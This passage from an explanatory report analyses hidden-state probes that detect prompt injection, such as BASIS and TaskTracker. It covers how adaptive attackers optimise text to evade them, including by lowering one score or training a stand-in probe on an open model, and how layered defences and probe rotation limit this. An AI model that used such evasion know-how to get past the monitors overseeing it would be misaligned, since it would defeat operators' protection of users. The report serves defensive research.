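The detector's perfect record against disguised wording therefore said little about how it would do against someone who knew about it.

The adapted attacks were probably not the strongest possible. In another experiment, the researchers optimised text to make the model obey more often, but obedience fell from 28% to 10%. They tested only one small model and describe the detector as a complement to other defences, not a defence on its own.

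BASIS, an attention-based detector, held up better in most tests. It rejects a prompt only when one probe finds an injection and another predicts that the injection will work. Qin and colleagues let an attacker see both probes' scores and used two standard optimisation methods against each probe. All the tests used Qwen3-8B on a sentiment task, with 50 attacks in each condition where the attacker adapted and 500 ordinary attacks for comparison.

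| Attack | Worked without the defence | Working attacks caught | Worked despite the defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not adapted | 10% | 94.0% | 0.6% |
| Against the breach probe, first method | 90% | 73.3% | 24.0% |
| Against the breach probe, second method | 100% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Against the existence probe, first method | 100% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Against the existence probe, second method | 98% | 100% | 0.0% |

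In the worst case, 12 of 50 attacks got through after the attacker adapted, compared with three of 500 before. Where none of the 50 attacks got through, the true success rate could still be about 6%.

BASIS flags an attack only when both of its scores are high, so an attacker can get past it by lowering either one, whereas an attack on the LLMail-Inject combination had to evade every detector. Requiring both scores also gives BASIS its main advantage, which is that it lets through attacks the model would resist anyway.

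These experiments also suggest that an attacker with full access can make attacks harder to detect without making them much less effective. The attacks that best evaded the breach probe still succeeded 90% of the time without the defence, compared with 98% to 100% for the other adapted attacks.

A probe is vulnerable because its score may depend on parts of the hidden state that have little influence on the model's behaviour. An attacker can then lower the score without making the model less likely to follow the injected command. A probe that read only the parts that determine whether the model follows the command would be harder to evade, because changing them to hide the attack would also tend to make the attack fail.

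Other detectors have the same problem. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey and colleagues found that optimised inputs can defeat many kinds of hidden-state monitor. Nasr and colleagues (2025) found that adaptive attacks beat most of the published defences they tested, including defences that don't use hidden states.

### Probes as a first filter

Despite these weaknesses, companies use probes as a first filter before a slower check, because probes reuse hidden states the model already computes and so need little extra computation. Kale and Vishwanath, citing the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, report that Anthropic runs injection probes on tool outputs across many of its products. Anthropic's Boris Cherny, quoted in ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*, named "prompt injection probes" as one of three layers of defence for Claude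 Opus 5. The others are the model's own alignment and Auto Mode, a protective feature of the coding agent Claude Code. Kale and Vishwanath also note that putting probes in front of larger classifiers has cut costs more than tenfold for risks other than injection.

The saving comes at the price of making the probe a weak point, because the slower check never sees an attack that the probe misses. The share of attacks caught is

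share caught = share the probe flags × share of those that the slower check confirms

If an adaptive attacker reduces the first check's detection rate to 48%, as happened with the layer-24 detector, more than half of the attacks go undetected even if the second check is perfect.

On the contest data, this arrangement would have missed many attacks that the two detectors could catch together. Of the first-phase emails, the Phi-3 version of TaskTracker caught 76.1%, the judge caught 99.4%, and at least one of them caught 99.6%, so about 75.9% were caught by both. With TaskTracker as the first filter, the system would have caught only that 75.9%, because the slower judge can remove false alarms but can't recover attacks that the filter misses. If both detectors had read every email, the system would have caught 99.6%. With Phi-4 in place of Phi-3, the filtered system would have caught about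 87.8%.

Another layer can make up for the probe's misses if it runs whether or not the probe raises an alarm. According to The Decoder, Auto Mode has one layer that scans incoming data for hidden instructions and another that blocks dangerous actions before the agent carries them out. An attack that gets past the scan still has to get past the check on the action. In tests of attacks through a browser, 3.7% succeeded against Claude Opus 5 without these layers and none succeeded with them.

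Attackers may still succeed against a detector even if one test measured an attack success rate of zero. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic recently made Auto Mode the default and links to a report titled *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*.

Operators can also limit what a successful attack can do. Anthropic recommends overlapping defences and restricted tool permissions, such as letting an agent read a database but not change it. Such a restriction holds even if the attacker has the weights of every detector.

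### How far secret weights help

An operator can keep a probe's weights secret even if everyone knows that the probe exists. The attacker then can't calculate how a change in the text would affect the score, and has to learn from whether attacks succeed. In a live product, a failed attack may look the same whether the probe blocked it or the model ignored it. The LLMail-Inject participants received separate feedback on these two outcomes, so the 44% of teams that beat TaskTracker probably had an easier task than an attacker facing a secret probe would.

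Keeping a probe secret helps less when the model is open. An attacker can download the same model, train a similar probe on a few hundred public examples and adapt the attack to evade it. An attacker can't read a closed model's hidden states, but may be able to use an open model as a stand-in. Dong and colleagues found that their Qwen3-8B probe detected injections in other models' runs about as well as those models' own probes did.

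The attacker's copy is useful only if attacks that evade it also evade the real probe. The contest replay gives a rough idea of how often this happens, because two versions of TaskTracker used the same training data with different models. On the first-phase emails, the Phi-3 version missed 23.9%, the Phi-4 version missed 11.9%, and both missed 7.3%. The Phi-4 version therefore missed about 30% of the emails that the Phi-3 version missed (7.3 / 23.9), compared with about 6% of the emails that the Phi-3 version caught.

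Some emails that evade one probe also evade another, so keeping a probe secret gives only limited protection. Evasion would probably carry over more often between probes on the same model, and more often still if the attacker had optimised the emails against a copy of the probe. But an operator who switched from the Phi-3 version to the Phi-4 version would have caught about 70% of the emails that had been getting through. Replacing a probe from time to time can therefore make many of an attacker's working emails useless, at least until the attacker adapts again.

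Adding a second detector of a different kind seems to give more protection than its accuracy alone suggests. The original text classifier and the Phi-3 version of TaskTracker together caught 89.0% of the first-phase emails, close to the 90.5% expected if their misses were unrelated. The two TaskTracker versions together caught 92.7%, well below the expected 97.2%, because they tended to miss the same emails. This fits the layer-24 result, in which attacks optimised against a probe hardly affected a text classifier. An attacker who knew about both detectors could try to evade both, but would need a text that gets past two systems with different weaknesses and still makes the model follow its instructions.
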